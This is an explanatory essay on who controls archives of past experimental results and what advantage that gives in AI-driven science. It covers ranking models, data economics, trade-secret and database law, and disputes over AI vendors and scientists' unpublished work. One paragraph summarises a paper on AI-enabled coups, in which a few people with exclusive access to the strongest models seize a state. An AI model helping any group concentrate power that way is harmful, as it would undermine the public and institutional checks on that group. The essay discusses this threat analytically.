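# Who controls the records of past experiments, and what power that gives in automated science

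## What an outcome archive is and how a model learns to rank experiments

An outcome archive is a collection of records of past experiments, including what someone tried, under what conditions, and what resulted, even when the experiment failed. Drug companies keep test results on their compounds, materials laboratories keep synthesis logs, and AI developers keep logs of training runs. Many of these archives are private. They matter more now that software proposes experiments and robots in some laboratories carry them out, because there are far more experiments worth trying than anyone can run. A model trained on past outcomes can help choose among them. Whoever controls the outcomes may therefore choose better than everyone else, though people disagree about how much power that gives and how long it lasts.

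Each entry in an archive is an experimental record, which gives the setting, the change or sample under test, and the measured result. Scientists seldom publish negative results, which come from experiments that did not work, although a model can learn a good deal from them. A ranking model predicts the results of candidate experiments so that a laboratory can run the most promising ones first. If the laboratory does not run the best candidate, the gain it misses is called its regret.

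### Why choosing has become the bottleneck

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid about $6.30 to have a language model score sixteen proposed changes to a training or inference setup. Running one such change typically took 42 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or about $127 at $3 an hour. Testing all sixteen would cost about $2,000.

Laboratory science has the same imbalance, with time and materials in place of chip-hours. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that wet-lab experiments may take months. In materials science, computer calculations have predicted millions of stable compounds, and making them is the slow part. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), the cost of one more hypothesis is heading towards zero while the cost of a physical test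 stays about the same, so automated idea generation just leaves more ideas waiting to be tested in the laboratory.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this as a selection problem and notes that the criteria for a good experiment can conflict. For example, the most informative experiment may not be the most urgent, and the most novel may be the least feasible. A ranking model usually avoids this conflict by predicting one number, such as accuracy or binding strength.

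### Three records

A public example from drug discovery is ChEMBL, a database of compound tests at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which held more than 17 million results in January 2021. The tutorial *ChEMBL Data Resource* prints one in full, a negative result from a 2004 journal article. It concerns the compound CHEMBL113081 and a human protein, DNA topoisomerase II alpha, which cells use to untangle their DNA. The assay (a standard laboratory test that measures one property of a compound) measured the IC50, the concentration at which the compound halves the protein's activity. The entry reads "greater than 100 micromolar", which means the compound had not halved the protein's activity even at 100 micromolar, a very high concentration for a drug.

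So negative results do sometimes reach print. But ChEMBL's curators can extract only what a paper contains, and even then the context may be stored where software can't easily use it. ChEMBL's *Restructuring of ACTIVITY data* (2025) explains that for older entries, details such as the threshold for labeling a result "not active" are still mostly in a comment field. A program that expects a number in a column will probably miss them.

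The materials example comes from the A-Lab, a self-driving lab (software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *The Precursor Genome*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) used it to heat 1,035 pairs of common powders, such as silver oxide with aluminium hydroxide, and published the whole set. Each record lists the two powders with their purity and supplier's product number, the proportions, the mass before and after, the temperature a sensor logged about once a minute, the raw X-ray scans that show which crystals formed, and a human expert's grade for the analysis. The outcome takes one of five values: the powders reacted completely, they reacted partially, one of them changed without forming the target, nothing happened, or the sample turned into something the robot could not handle, such as a liquid or a clay.

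Walters and colleagues held each pair at its top temperature for only an hour, partly to catch the pairs that fail or react slowly. They write that the published literature on synthesis overwhelmingly reports successful routes and rarely preserves handling logs or raw measurements, so most of this information would be missing from an ordinary paper. A chemist choosing the next temperature would want to know about the partial reactions, because they are near misses.

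What a laboratory records also affects how widely a model's predictions apply. Scragg (2026), in *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials*, distinguishes a machine's settings from the conditions inside the reactor. Records of heater settings and flow rates are enough to tune the machine that produced them, but a model trained on them has limited ability to predict results on other machines. For results to transfer, the records must include the actual temperatures and pressures.

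The third record is a training run. For every run, Wang and colleagues stored the starting model and data, the budget, the reference recipe and its score, the exact code change, the raw measurements, the random seed and whether the run finished. One run changed the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training) in Nanochat, a small open language model, to a variant of an optimizer called Muon. The result was worse by 0.036 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Repeated runs of the unchanged recipe with different seeds had a standard deviation of only about 0.006, so the drop in performance is very unlikely to be chance.

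This record shows why an archive should keep an experiment's settings along with its headline result. Similar Muon changes had mostly helped other models, and a simple predictor that looked up the most similar past changes forecast a gain of 0.018. But Nanochat's recipe already used Muon, and without the reference recipe in the record, there would be no way to distinguish this case from the earlier ones.

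### How a ranking model uses the records

There are two main ways to turn records into a ranking. The older one is to fit a model to them. An analyst describes every past experiment $i$ as a list of numbers $x_i$ (which chemical groups a compound contains, say, or which words appear in a code change) and pairs it with the measured gain $g_i$. A standard method called ridge regression, one of the baselines that Wang and colleagues used, then picks a constant $b$ and a list of weights $w$ that minimise

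$$\sum_i \left(g_i - b - x_i^\top w\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error on past experiments. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the model from fitting a few chance results too closely. The analyst sets the strength of this penalty, $\lambda$, by holding out some of the records and checking which value predicts them best. To rank new candidates, the analyst computes $b + x^\top w$ for each one and sorts them. The laboratory runs the top few, adds the results to the archive and fits the model again. According to Scragg, self-driving labs mostly work in this loop, often with a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, so that the software can pick the experiment likely to be most informative.

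Predicting every gain accurately is more than the job requires, though. A laboratory that plans to throw out half its candidates only needs the good ones to land in the other half. Xu and colleagues built their ranking model around this. They took a language model, gave it an output that produces a single score, and trained it on 40,733 past proposals with known results across twelve scientific tasks. The training compared pairs, one proposal from the best 5% and one from the rest, and penalised the model whenever the better proposal did not score clearly higher:

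$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})}\right).$$

On 5,783 new proposals for the same tasks, the researchers could discard the lower-scoring half and still keep 82% of the top 5% by measured performance. Discarding half at random would have kept 50%. The same model did worse when trained to predict the performance figures themselves.

In the newer method, the user pastes the records into the prompt of a general-purpose language model and asks for a forecast, without fitting a model to them. Wang and colleagues' prompt described the starting recipe, the budget, the metric and the proposed change, followed by the past records as text. The model replied with its median estimate of the gain, and the researchers sorted the candidates by that number. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) uses comparisons instead. A judge model compares two candidates and picks the one more likely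 to help, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. A candidate gets a vote only if the model picks it both times. Ranking five candidates this way takes twenty calls. The system then runs the winner and adds its result to the archive.

It is unclear how many records the prompt needs. Xu and colleagues showed a language model four similar past proposals with their results, and it ranked no better than language models that saw none. Wang and colleagues supplied between 34 and 536 records per prompt, and rankings improved. The number of records may explain the different results, but the tasks and prompts also differed, and neither team tested the other's setup.

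Researchers usually score a ranking in one of two ways. Rank correlation (Spearman's version is the common one) compares the predicted order of all the candidates with the order that the experiments reveal. It is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Regret looks only at the top. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the model picks three candidates out of sixteen, and

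$$\text{regret} = (\text{best gain among all } 16) - (\text{best gain among the 3 chosen}).$$

If the best of the sixteen candidates would have added 2.0 points of accuracy and the best of the three adds 1.5, the regret is 0.5. A model can have both a high rank correlation and a high regret if it sorts the mediocre and bad candidates almost perfectly but misses the one that would have helped most.

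### What a better ranking is worth

Under some simple assumptions the value of a better ranking follows from one formula. Suppose a laboratory has $n$ candidates, their true gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and it runs only the one that its model ranks highest. Measure every gain from the average candidate. If predictions and true gains are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then a candidate whose prediction lies $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected true gain of $r z \sigma$. The highest of $n$ predictions lies, on average, $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. So

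$$\text{expected gain} = r \times m_n \times \sigma .$$

For sixteen candidates, $m_{16}$ is 1.77. A model with $r = 0.4$ gets $0.4 \times 1.77 = 0.71$ standard deviations, and one with $r = 0.7$ gets 1.24. If the candidates are changes to a training recipe whose effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the first model gets 1.4 points and the second gets 2.5, using the same sixteen ideas and a single run.

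These values of $r$ are realistic. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule. On its small machine-learning tasks, the best of five language models had an $r$ of about 0.7, and the weakest two were near 0.4.

The weaker model needs to consider about 600 candidates to do as well as the stronger one does with sixteen. It needs $0.4 \times m_n$ to equal 1.24, so $m_n$ has to be about 3.09. The expected maximum $m_n$ grows very slowly with $n$. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 3.04 for 500 draws, and its approximation for larger samples puts 3.09 at roughly 600.

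| Correlation $r$ | Expected gain, top-ranked of 16 (in $\sigma$) | Expected regret (in $\sigma$) | Candidates needed for a gain of 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.77 | no number is enough |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | about 600 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 0.53 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0 | 6 |

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery as a filter in which a laboratory test correlates imperfectly with success in patients, again with normal distributions. It measures the share of selected candidates that would truly succeed. Over much of the range studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased that share more than testing ten times as many compounds, and when the correlation was very low, testing more compounds hardly helped. The formula above behaves similarly. A model with $r = 0.4$ and a million candidates has an expected gain of about 1.9 standard deviations, and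 so does a model with $r = 0.5$ and ten thousand candidates.

The inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s and the cost of testing a compound later fell tenfold. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the industry's tests became, on average, worse predictors of what happens in patients. Their explanation is unproven, but it is a reason not to judge drug research by the number of candidates it produces.

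The figure of 600 depends on assumptions that real archives will not meet exactly.

- **Shape of the gains.** Real gains need not be normal. Bansal and colleagues found that most ideas changed the score very little, with a few large effects in both directions. Scannell and Bosley reran their model with other distributions and got results that were often similar but sometimes different.
- **The same $r$ everywhere.** The formula assumes that the model is as good at separating excellent candidates from very good ones as at separating good from bad. Xu and colleagues argue that the first task is harder. If so, the formula flatters every ranking model, and probably most of all the one that leans on the extreme end of a 600-candidate list.
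- **Independent candidates.** Six hundred proposals are not six hundred ideas. Xu and colleagues found that the more a language model knows about a task, the more its proposals repeat one another. This also counts against the weaker ranker.
- **Free proposals and scoring.** At the prices that Wang and colleagues paid, scoring 600 candidates would cost about 240 dollars, or roughly two runs. That is cheap if a run costs thousands and hard to justify if it costs 127 dollars.
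- **Clean measurements.** Noise in the measured gains makes $r$ look lower than it is. Bansal and colleagues ran every idea only once, so part of what their models failed to predict may have been chance.

The $r$ in the formula is the Pearson correlation. Under the normal assumption, it is close to the Spearman rank correlation, so an $r$ of 0.7 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.68.

### The archive, the model and the samples

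An outcome archive is separate from the model trained on it and from the physical material its records describe, though a laboratory may own all three. The A-Lab's archive is a structured text file under an open licence, and anyone can download it. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) uses the same 1,035 reactions to work towards a predictor of the temperature at which a pair of reactants begins to react, which someone could publish or withhold separately. The leftover powder from each reaction is kept in a labelled plastic vial. Whoever holds the vials can measure a property that nobody thought to record, which a copy of the file does not allow.

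A drug company has the same three assets: a screening library, which is the physical collection of compounds it tests in bulk; an archive of the test results; and ranking models fitted to those results. It could sell the library and keep the results, or license a model to a partner without sharing any records. Several companies can also train one model together without moving their data, a technique called federated learning. A departing employee can steal a results file or a model's weights on a drive, but not the compound library.

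The value someone can get from a model without the archive depends on which of the two ranking methods the owner uses. A fitted model holds part of the archive's value in its weights, so someone who obtains the weights can rank new candidates without seeing the records, at least until the assay or recipe changes and the model needs refitting. If the owner instead puts the records in a prompt, the language model may be a commercial one that anybody can rent, and the owner's advantage lies almost entirely in the records.

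## The case that archives concentrate power

Most of the executives and investors interviewed in pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* thought that data, rather than machine-learning methods, now set drug-discovery companies apart. "The algorithms are all open source and the same," said Ramy Farid, who runs the molecular simulation software company Schrödinger. He added that anyone who claims the algorithm as a competitive advantage is lying. Marta Zanchi of the venture firm NINA Capital has watched start-ups try, without much success, to sell drug companies software that proposes new molecules. Many of them now offer to develop drugs jointly instead. She expects the most value to go to companies that can find and combine hard-to-get data.

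Some companies put great effort into collecting proprietary data. Basecamp Research has collected genetic samples from more than 200 places in 33 countries. Revalia Bio takes donated human organs that surgeons cannot transplant, keeps them working for a few days and samples them repeatedly. In BioSpace's *AI Drug Discovery Platforms Face New Investor Bar*, Akshay Rai of the investment firm Premji Invest and Viswa Colluru, chief executive of the drug developer Enveda, say that a company's value ultimately depends on its proprietary data, which founders often neglect in favor of the model.

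The people making this claim have something to gain from it. Premji led a $150 million funding round for Enveda, and Schrödinger and Basecamp build their products on data they produce themselves. Farid's statement is also too sweeping, since Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company under the same parent as Google, keeps its own model closed. But the argument still holds if some algorithms are private, as long as a rival can get a comparable algorithm much more easily than comparable records.

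*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), by the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern, describes how a commercial advantage could lead to concentrated power. It argues that if returns to data grow with scale, a company that enters a research field early could hold a lasting lead just by controlling the data, without relying on patents. *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, makes a broader argument that lists data alongside computing power as a source of the largest technology companies' dominance.

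In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI systems could seize control of a state. Their argument is about access to models, but training logs matter to it if they help one developer improve its models faster than anyone else, because that developer might then have the most capable systems to itself for a while.

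### The feedback loop

The claim that a lead in records will grow, and not just persist, rests on a loop:

1. A laboratory runs experiments and adds the results to its archive, failures included.
2. Its ranking model learns from the larger archive and predicts the next experiments more accurately.
3. The laboratory picks better candidates, so each experiment brings a larger gain.
4. The gains bring in money, through a drug licence, a better product or a new round of investment.
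5. The money pays for more experiments than rivals can afford, and their results go into the archive.

Two equations are enough to describe it. Let $E_t$ be the number of experiments the laboratory runs in year $t$, $N_t$ the number of records it already holds, and $r(N_t)$ the correlation between its model's predictions and the true gains. By the formula above, an experiment brings an average gain of $r \times m \times \sigma$, where $m$ depends on how many candidates compete for each slot. If one unit of gain pays for $\kappa$ further experiments, then

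$$E_{t+1} = \kappa\, m\, \sigma\, r(N_t)\, E_t, \qquad N_{t+1} = N_t + E_t .$$

The laboratory grows if $r$ is above the break-even accuracy, $1/(\kappa m \sigma)$, and shrinks if $r$ is below it. Suppose the break-even accuracy is 0.4, and two laboratories each start with 100 experiments a year. The one with $r = 0.4$ runs 100 every year. The one with $r = 0.7$ runs 175 in the second year, 306 in the third and 536 in the fourth, even if its model never improves. If the extra results also raise $r$, the gap widens faster.

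The gap between the archives grows much more slowly than the gap between the budgets. After three years the leader has added 581 records, less than twice the follower's 300. The example's assumption that gains bring in money at the same rate, however many there are, also favors the leader.

### What has to hold for the loop to run

A larger archive improves ranking only if accuracy is still rising with the number of records. Accuracy can't rise forever, because $r$ can't exceed 1 and noisy measurements keep it below that. If a ranking model reaches its best accuracy with ten thousand records, a company with a million records can't rank any better than a company with ten thousand.

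Old records also lose relevance. When a laboratory replaces an assay or an AI developer changes its training recipe, some of the archive no longer helps plan the next experiment. Suppose a fraction $d$ of the useful records becomes obsolete each year, so that $N_{t+1} = (1-d)N_t + E_t$, where $N_t$ is the number of useful records at the start of year $t$ and $E_t$ is the number of experiments run that year. A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a year and loses 20% of its useful records annually will never have more than about 5,000 useful ones, however long it has been collecting. If it stopped experimenting, only about a third of them would still be useful after five years. In that case, a long history adds little, and whoever runs the most experiments now has the advantage. Power could still become concentrated, but more through budgets than through old records.

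For archives to concentrate power, rivals must be unable to rebuild the records cheaply, and the cases differ enormously. At $127 a run, reproducing the largest set of records that Wang and colleagues put in a prompt would cost a rival about $68,000. By contrast, the drug company Eli Lilly values the data behind its TuneLab models at more than $1 billion, according to *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), a survey of life sciences data deals by the law firm Goodwin. Simulation might avoid such costs. Farid thinks that experiments could never supply enough data for a general model of chemistry, "no matter how proprietary" the data are, because the number of possible molecules is effectively infinite. Schrödinger calculates its training data from physics instead. If that works well, it weakens the position of companies whose main asset is a large collection of old measurements.

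Finally, the owner must be able to stop others from using the archive. If the results leak, or partners can reuse them freely, everyone's ranking improves and the loop no longer favours one laboratory.

### What the economic models add

Economists have modelled parts of this argument, though mostly with other kinds of data in mind. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, draws the commercial version as a circle in which more data make a better product, which brings more customers and so more data. The full model is in Hagiu and Wright (2023), *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*. In a simplified form of it, a customer who buys from firm $i$ gets

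$$s_i + f(N_i) - p_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the value of the basic product, $f(N_i)$ is the value added by learning from $N_i$ past customers, and $p_i$ is the price. Suppose a leader and a newcomer have equally good basic products and equal costs, and the newcomer sells at cost. The leader can then charge a premium of up to $f(N_{\text{leader}}) - f(N_{\text{newcomer}})$ and still win the customer.

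So the size of the lead matters less than the shape of $f$. If every tenfold increase in data adds the same value, a tenfold lead earns the same premium whether the firms hold thousands of records or millions. If $f$ has a ceiling, the premium vanishes once the newcomer also reaches that ceiling. A newcomer that expects to catch up may also sell below cost for a while, since each sale brings it data. Hagiu and Wright find that a firm's advantage depends on the shape of the firms' learning curves, how those curves differ, how much data the firms already have, and what customers believe.

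In the model, a product can learn across users, so that one customer's data improve it for everyone, or within a user, so that it adapts to one customer over time. Within-user learning could tie a laboratory to its AI supplier. An agent with two years of records of the laboratory's failed experiments is more useful than a new one, and the laboratory would lose that benefit by switching if it could not take the records with it.

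Archives fit the model imperfectly, because a drug company needs money, not customers, to get more data. The economists Hagiu and Wright describe the same loop in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, but write that people usually overestimate the advantage.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), ask why firms keep data to themselves when sharing would make everyone more productive. Data are non-rival, which means that any number of firms can use the same file at once without wearing it out. A stripped-down version of their model gives each firm the same number of workers $\ell$ and lets output depend on the data $D$ it can use:

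$$y = D^{\eta}\,\ell, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1 .$$

Producing $y$ units of output also generates $y$ units of data. A firm that uses only its own data has $D = y$, which gives $y = \ell^{1/(1-\eta)}$. If $M$ identical firms pool their data, each has $D = My$, and every firm's output is $M^{\eta/(1-\eta)}$ times larger. With ten firms and $\eta = 0.1$, each firm produces about 29% more with the same number of workers.

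In Jones and Tonetti's full model, firms that own the data still hoard them, because selling data raises the chance that a buyer will develop a better product and take the market. Each firm is protecting itself, so the hoarding can persist even when everyone knows that pooling would raise total output. This reasoning applies well to experimental records, but their proposed remedy, giving consumers ownership of the data, applies less well. In their model data are a free by-product of sales, whereas a laboratory has to pay for each experiment and might run fewer if it had to share the results.

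Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl study what prediction does to a search. Their *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018) starts from the number of combinations that researchers could try. With 30 pieces of existing knowledge, each of which can be in or out, there are $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion, and every further piece doubles the number. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), a company ranks the candidates by their predicted chance of success and tests them in order until one works or testing stops being worthwhile. If $h_k$ is the chance that the $k$th test succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, $V$ is the value of a success and $c$ is the cost of a test, the expected profit from up to $n$ tests is

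$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{k-1})\,\left(h_k V - c\right).$$

The product in front is the probability that the company reaches test $k$. The company should continue as long as $h_k V$ exceeds $c$.

Suppose a success is worth $100 million and a test costs $1 million. A company that cannot tell its candidates apart, each with a 0.5% chance of success, expects a test to return $0.5 million, so it never starts. If a rival's ranking model finds ten candidates with a 5% chance each, and the rival stops at its first success, it has a 40% chance of succeeding and an expected profit of about $32 million. In this example the better ranking model determines who takes part at all, a stronger effect than a faster search. The example assumes the predictions, so it cannot show that an archive would produce them. Agrawal and colleagues also stress that better predictions may bring little without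 more capacity to test them, which suggests that an archive is worth most to an owner with enough laboratories to test what it predicts.

### How owners keep others out

The simplest way for a company to control the records of its experiments is to keep them secret. In the United States and the European Union, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register anything, and the protection has no expiry date. A patent applicant has to publish the invention, and the protection normally ends after twenty years. Failed experiments rarely give a company anything to patent, so secrecy suits negative results especially well.

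Secrecy leaves a large gap in an owner's protection, however. The owner can sue an employee who takes the file but not a rival who reruns the experiments. Goodwin points out that trade secret law also allows reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it. This is a risk for anyone who licenses out a model, because researchers have documented attacks that make models reveal their training data.

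A 1996 European Union directive also created a property right in databases. For fifteen years, a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. A substantial new investment can start another fifteen-year term. The right applies even to people who have no contract with the maker.

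It is less clear that the EU's database right covers experimental results. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, a 2004 case about lists of racehorses, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data doesn't count towards the investment needed to qualify for the right, while money spent on finding and checking existing material does. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a laboratory that measures how strongly a compound binds to a protein is creating data or finding it. A publisher that compiles reactions from journals has a stronger claim. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also removes the right for data that connected devices generate, which may include readings from networked laboratory instruments. The United States has no equivalent right, and its Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright does not protect facts.

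Owners who want to earn money from an archive without giving it away therefore rely mainly on contracts. In the most common arrangement Goodwin describes, the owner of an AI model runs the analysis and gives the customer only the results. Increasingly, though, companies license the model itself. GSK has licensed cancer models from Noetik, and Pfizer has a licence from Chai Discovery, whose models help design biologics (drugs such as antibodies).

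Data often flow in both directions in these deals. A drug company may hand over its compound libraries and its records of abandoned programmes and clinical safety, and sometimes it lets the model owner train on them as part of the price. The contract can limit how the model owner uses the data, require it to delete them, and give the drug company a right to audit. But deleting the files does not remove what a model has already learned from them. If a company contributes twenty years of failed programmes and the deal ends, the model owner can erase every file and still bring a better model to its next customer, who may be a direct rival of the first. Some of the advantage has then moved from the company that paid for the experiments to the company that owns the model.

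The same problem can hurt a customer that tunes a licensed model on its own records. If the agreement gives the tuned model to the licensor when the licence ends, the customer keeps its files but has to start again with another model. If the agreement doesn't cover ownership of the tuned model, the two sides may dispute it. Goodwin also advises parties to settle whether a licensee may use a model's outputs to train a competing one. Without a ban, a licensee could query the model many thousands of times and fit its own ranking model to the outputs.

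### AI vendors and other people's results

Drug companies, AI developers and specialist data collectors mostly hold records of their own experiments, while publishers hold records they gathered from the literature. An AI vendor can also receive unpublished results from many competing laboratories when scientists paste them into a chat or let an agent work on their files.

AI vendors can study what scientists are working on through the messages they send. *Science at the Frontier* (2026), by Liao, Shan and Chatterji, who all have ties to OpenAI, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT, an average of more than 270 each. The average scientist used it mostly for reading and writing. But scientists exploring new directions often asked what to investigate, and those with a specific question usually typed it in and asked the model to refine or evaluate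 it. The paper is not evidence that OpenAI uses this information to choose its own research. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic says that data on real-world AI use are "concentrated in a handful of labs". It let three outside groups design studies of such data but collected the data for them itself.

A vendor can learn from chats without training on them. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises a report by Tom Howarth in *Science*, describes how analysing many conversations together could show which problems attract attention, where researchers are stuck and which lines of work seem close to a breakthrough. A small community that keeps discussing one unusual problem would stand out. A contract that forbids training may still allow this sort of analysis, which would give the vendor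 something close to a ranking of research problems even if no one copied any results.

The worry is greater when the vendor does science itself. Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in spring 2026. On September 23 it announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, and narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 written reports. One report described a known type of enzyme next to a partner gene and a long run of evenly spaced repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, but its function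 is unknown.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. The group had not published its findings. The Irish Times republished the New York Times article as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the group had known of the repeats for over a year and had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information.

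Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not accuse the company of taking his work on purpose and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance and prior knowledge than Anthropic's account suggested.

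There is some support for his explanation. Anthropic's announcement said that its scientists' part was limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny compared this with the technical report, which says that the search ran without human intervention but that the authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many in the field already knew about these systems. An agent could also have found the pattern by searching the DNA for repeats. None of this rules out a leak from the transcripts. Outsiders can't check, because the evidence that would settle it (what Anthropic trained on, and who opened which conversations) is in the company's private logs.

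*AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (Zhang 张, 2026) describes a similar dispute in mathematics that began two weeks earlier. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent a year working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On September 7 Buckmaster announced progress, and the next day OpenAI said that its agents had solved the problem. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained on what the two had typed into its tools. OpenAI denied it and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was public.

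Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Resolution, told Zhang that scientists should expect more such collisions even if vendors never touch their data, because capable agents can keep making discoveries from published knowledge alone. If he is right, private transcripts add little to what a strong model can already do, and the vendors' power comes mainly from their models and computing.

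Some scientists have changed their habits anyway. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Mestre said he would stop using Claude. Zhang reports that Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, after replacing variable names with generic labels that reveal nothing about the experiment. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, forbids its outside reviewers from uploading confidential grant applications to AI models.

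## The case that the advantage is small or short-lived

Irving's point about published knowledge is one of several arguments that a private archive gives its owner only a small or brief lead. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that search results improve less and less as data are added. Luca Naef and Michael Bronstein argue in *Black-box data* (2026) that records left over from past research are poorly suited to machine learning and that biologists should generate new data designed for models. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce". Others expect general-purpose models, physical simulation or extra computing power to make private records unnecessary.

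### Diminishing returns

When an analyst estimates an average from $n$ independent measurements, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 100 measurements to 10,000 removes nine-tenths of the error. Adding another 10,000 removes only 29% of the remaining error.

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) studied Amazon's retail forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*. Theory predicted that errors would fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{T}$, where $N$ is the number of products and $T$ is how long each has been on sale. A longer history of the same product did improve the forecasts, but adding more products made almost no difference. If experimental records behave the same way, a laboratory would gain from more results on the protein it is studying and very little from results on unrelated proteins.

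Web search is the industry that economists have studied most closely. In raw search logs, users click on results far more often for popular queries than for rare ones, but this gap overstates the value of data if popular queries are simply easier to answer. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by following about 18,000 queries that were fairly new to two large search engines and later became moderately popular. Over a query's first 1,000 clicks, its click-through rate rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with a gap of about 20 points between popular and rare queries in the raw logs.

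Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Microsoft's internal logs to track a sample of 43,991 search terms for a year. Bing had not seen any of these terms in the previous year. They counted only the changes in clicks that came from a new top-ranked result. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same benefit, and with all of Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. The researchers combined this with a field experiment on 2,354 users and predicted that sharing the data would leave Google's share of the US desktop market at 88.9%. They call this part speculative, and it covers only new queries. One of the five researchers has consulted for Google in litigation, and three used to work at Microsoft Research.

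An advantage may also fade once a rival has to learn for itself. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 2.3 million users at a Chinese technology company that had been mixing a leading search engine's autocomplete suggestions with its own. For 108 days the company removed the leader's suggestions for a randomly chosen group of these users. Clicks on suggestions were 8% to 9% lower in the first three weeks but only about 4% lower in the last few, probably because the company collected more of its own data once it stopped relying on the leader's. However, the company's search suggestions had about 100 million monthly users, and a small laboratory could not rebuild its records nearly so fast.

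People who think archives concentrate power can accept these curves and still disagree about what follows. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so a tenfold lead in data keeps its value, as in Hagiu and Wright's model. Small differences can also matter. For search engines, He and colleagues point out that if a newcomer could reach a click-through rate of 60% with no history, and established engines get about 70%, then they compete over a range of 10 points, and a difference of 2 or 3 points is 20% to 30% of it. Scannell and Bosley's model suggests that small gains in accuracy can matter in drug discovery too.

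The best experimental evidence for this case comes from Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Cliqz answered the same queries with the same algorithm but different amounts of data on past searches. More data hardly improved the results for popular queries, where Cliqz already matched Google, but helped a lot with rare ones, which made up 74% of the traffic. A laboratory's candidates are probably more like rare queries, because a laboratory has little reason to test something whose result is already well known.

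Counting records may also understate the value of a detailed archive. Using Yahoo's search data, Schäfer and Sapi (2023, *Complementarities in learning from data*) found that more data on each user made learning across users more efficient. The holder of an archive with detailed records of each experiment might similarly learn more from every new one, though nobody can infer that from search data alone.

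### Old records made for other purposes

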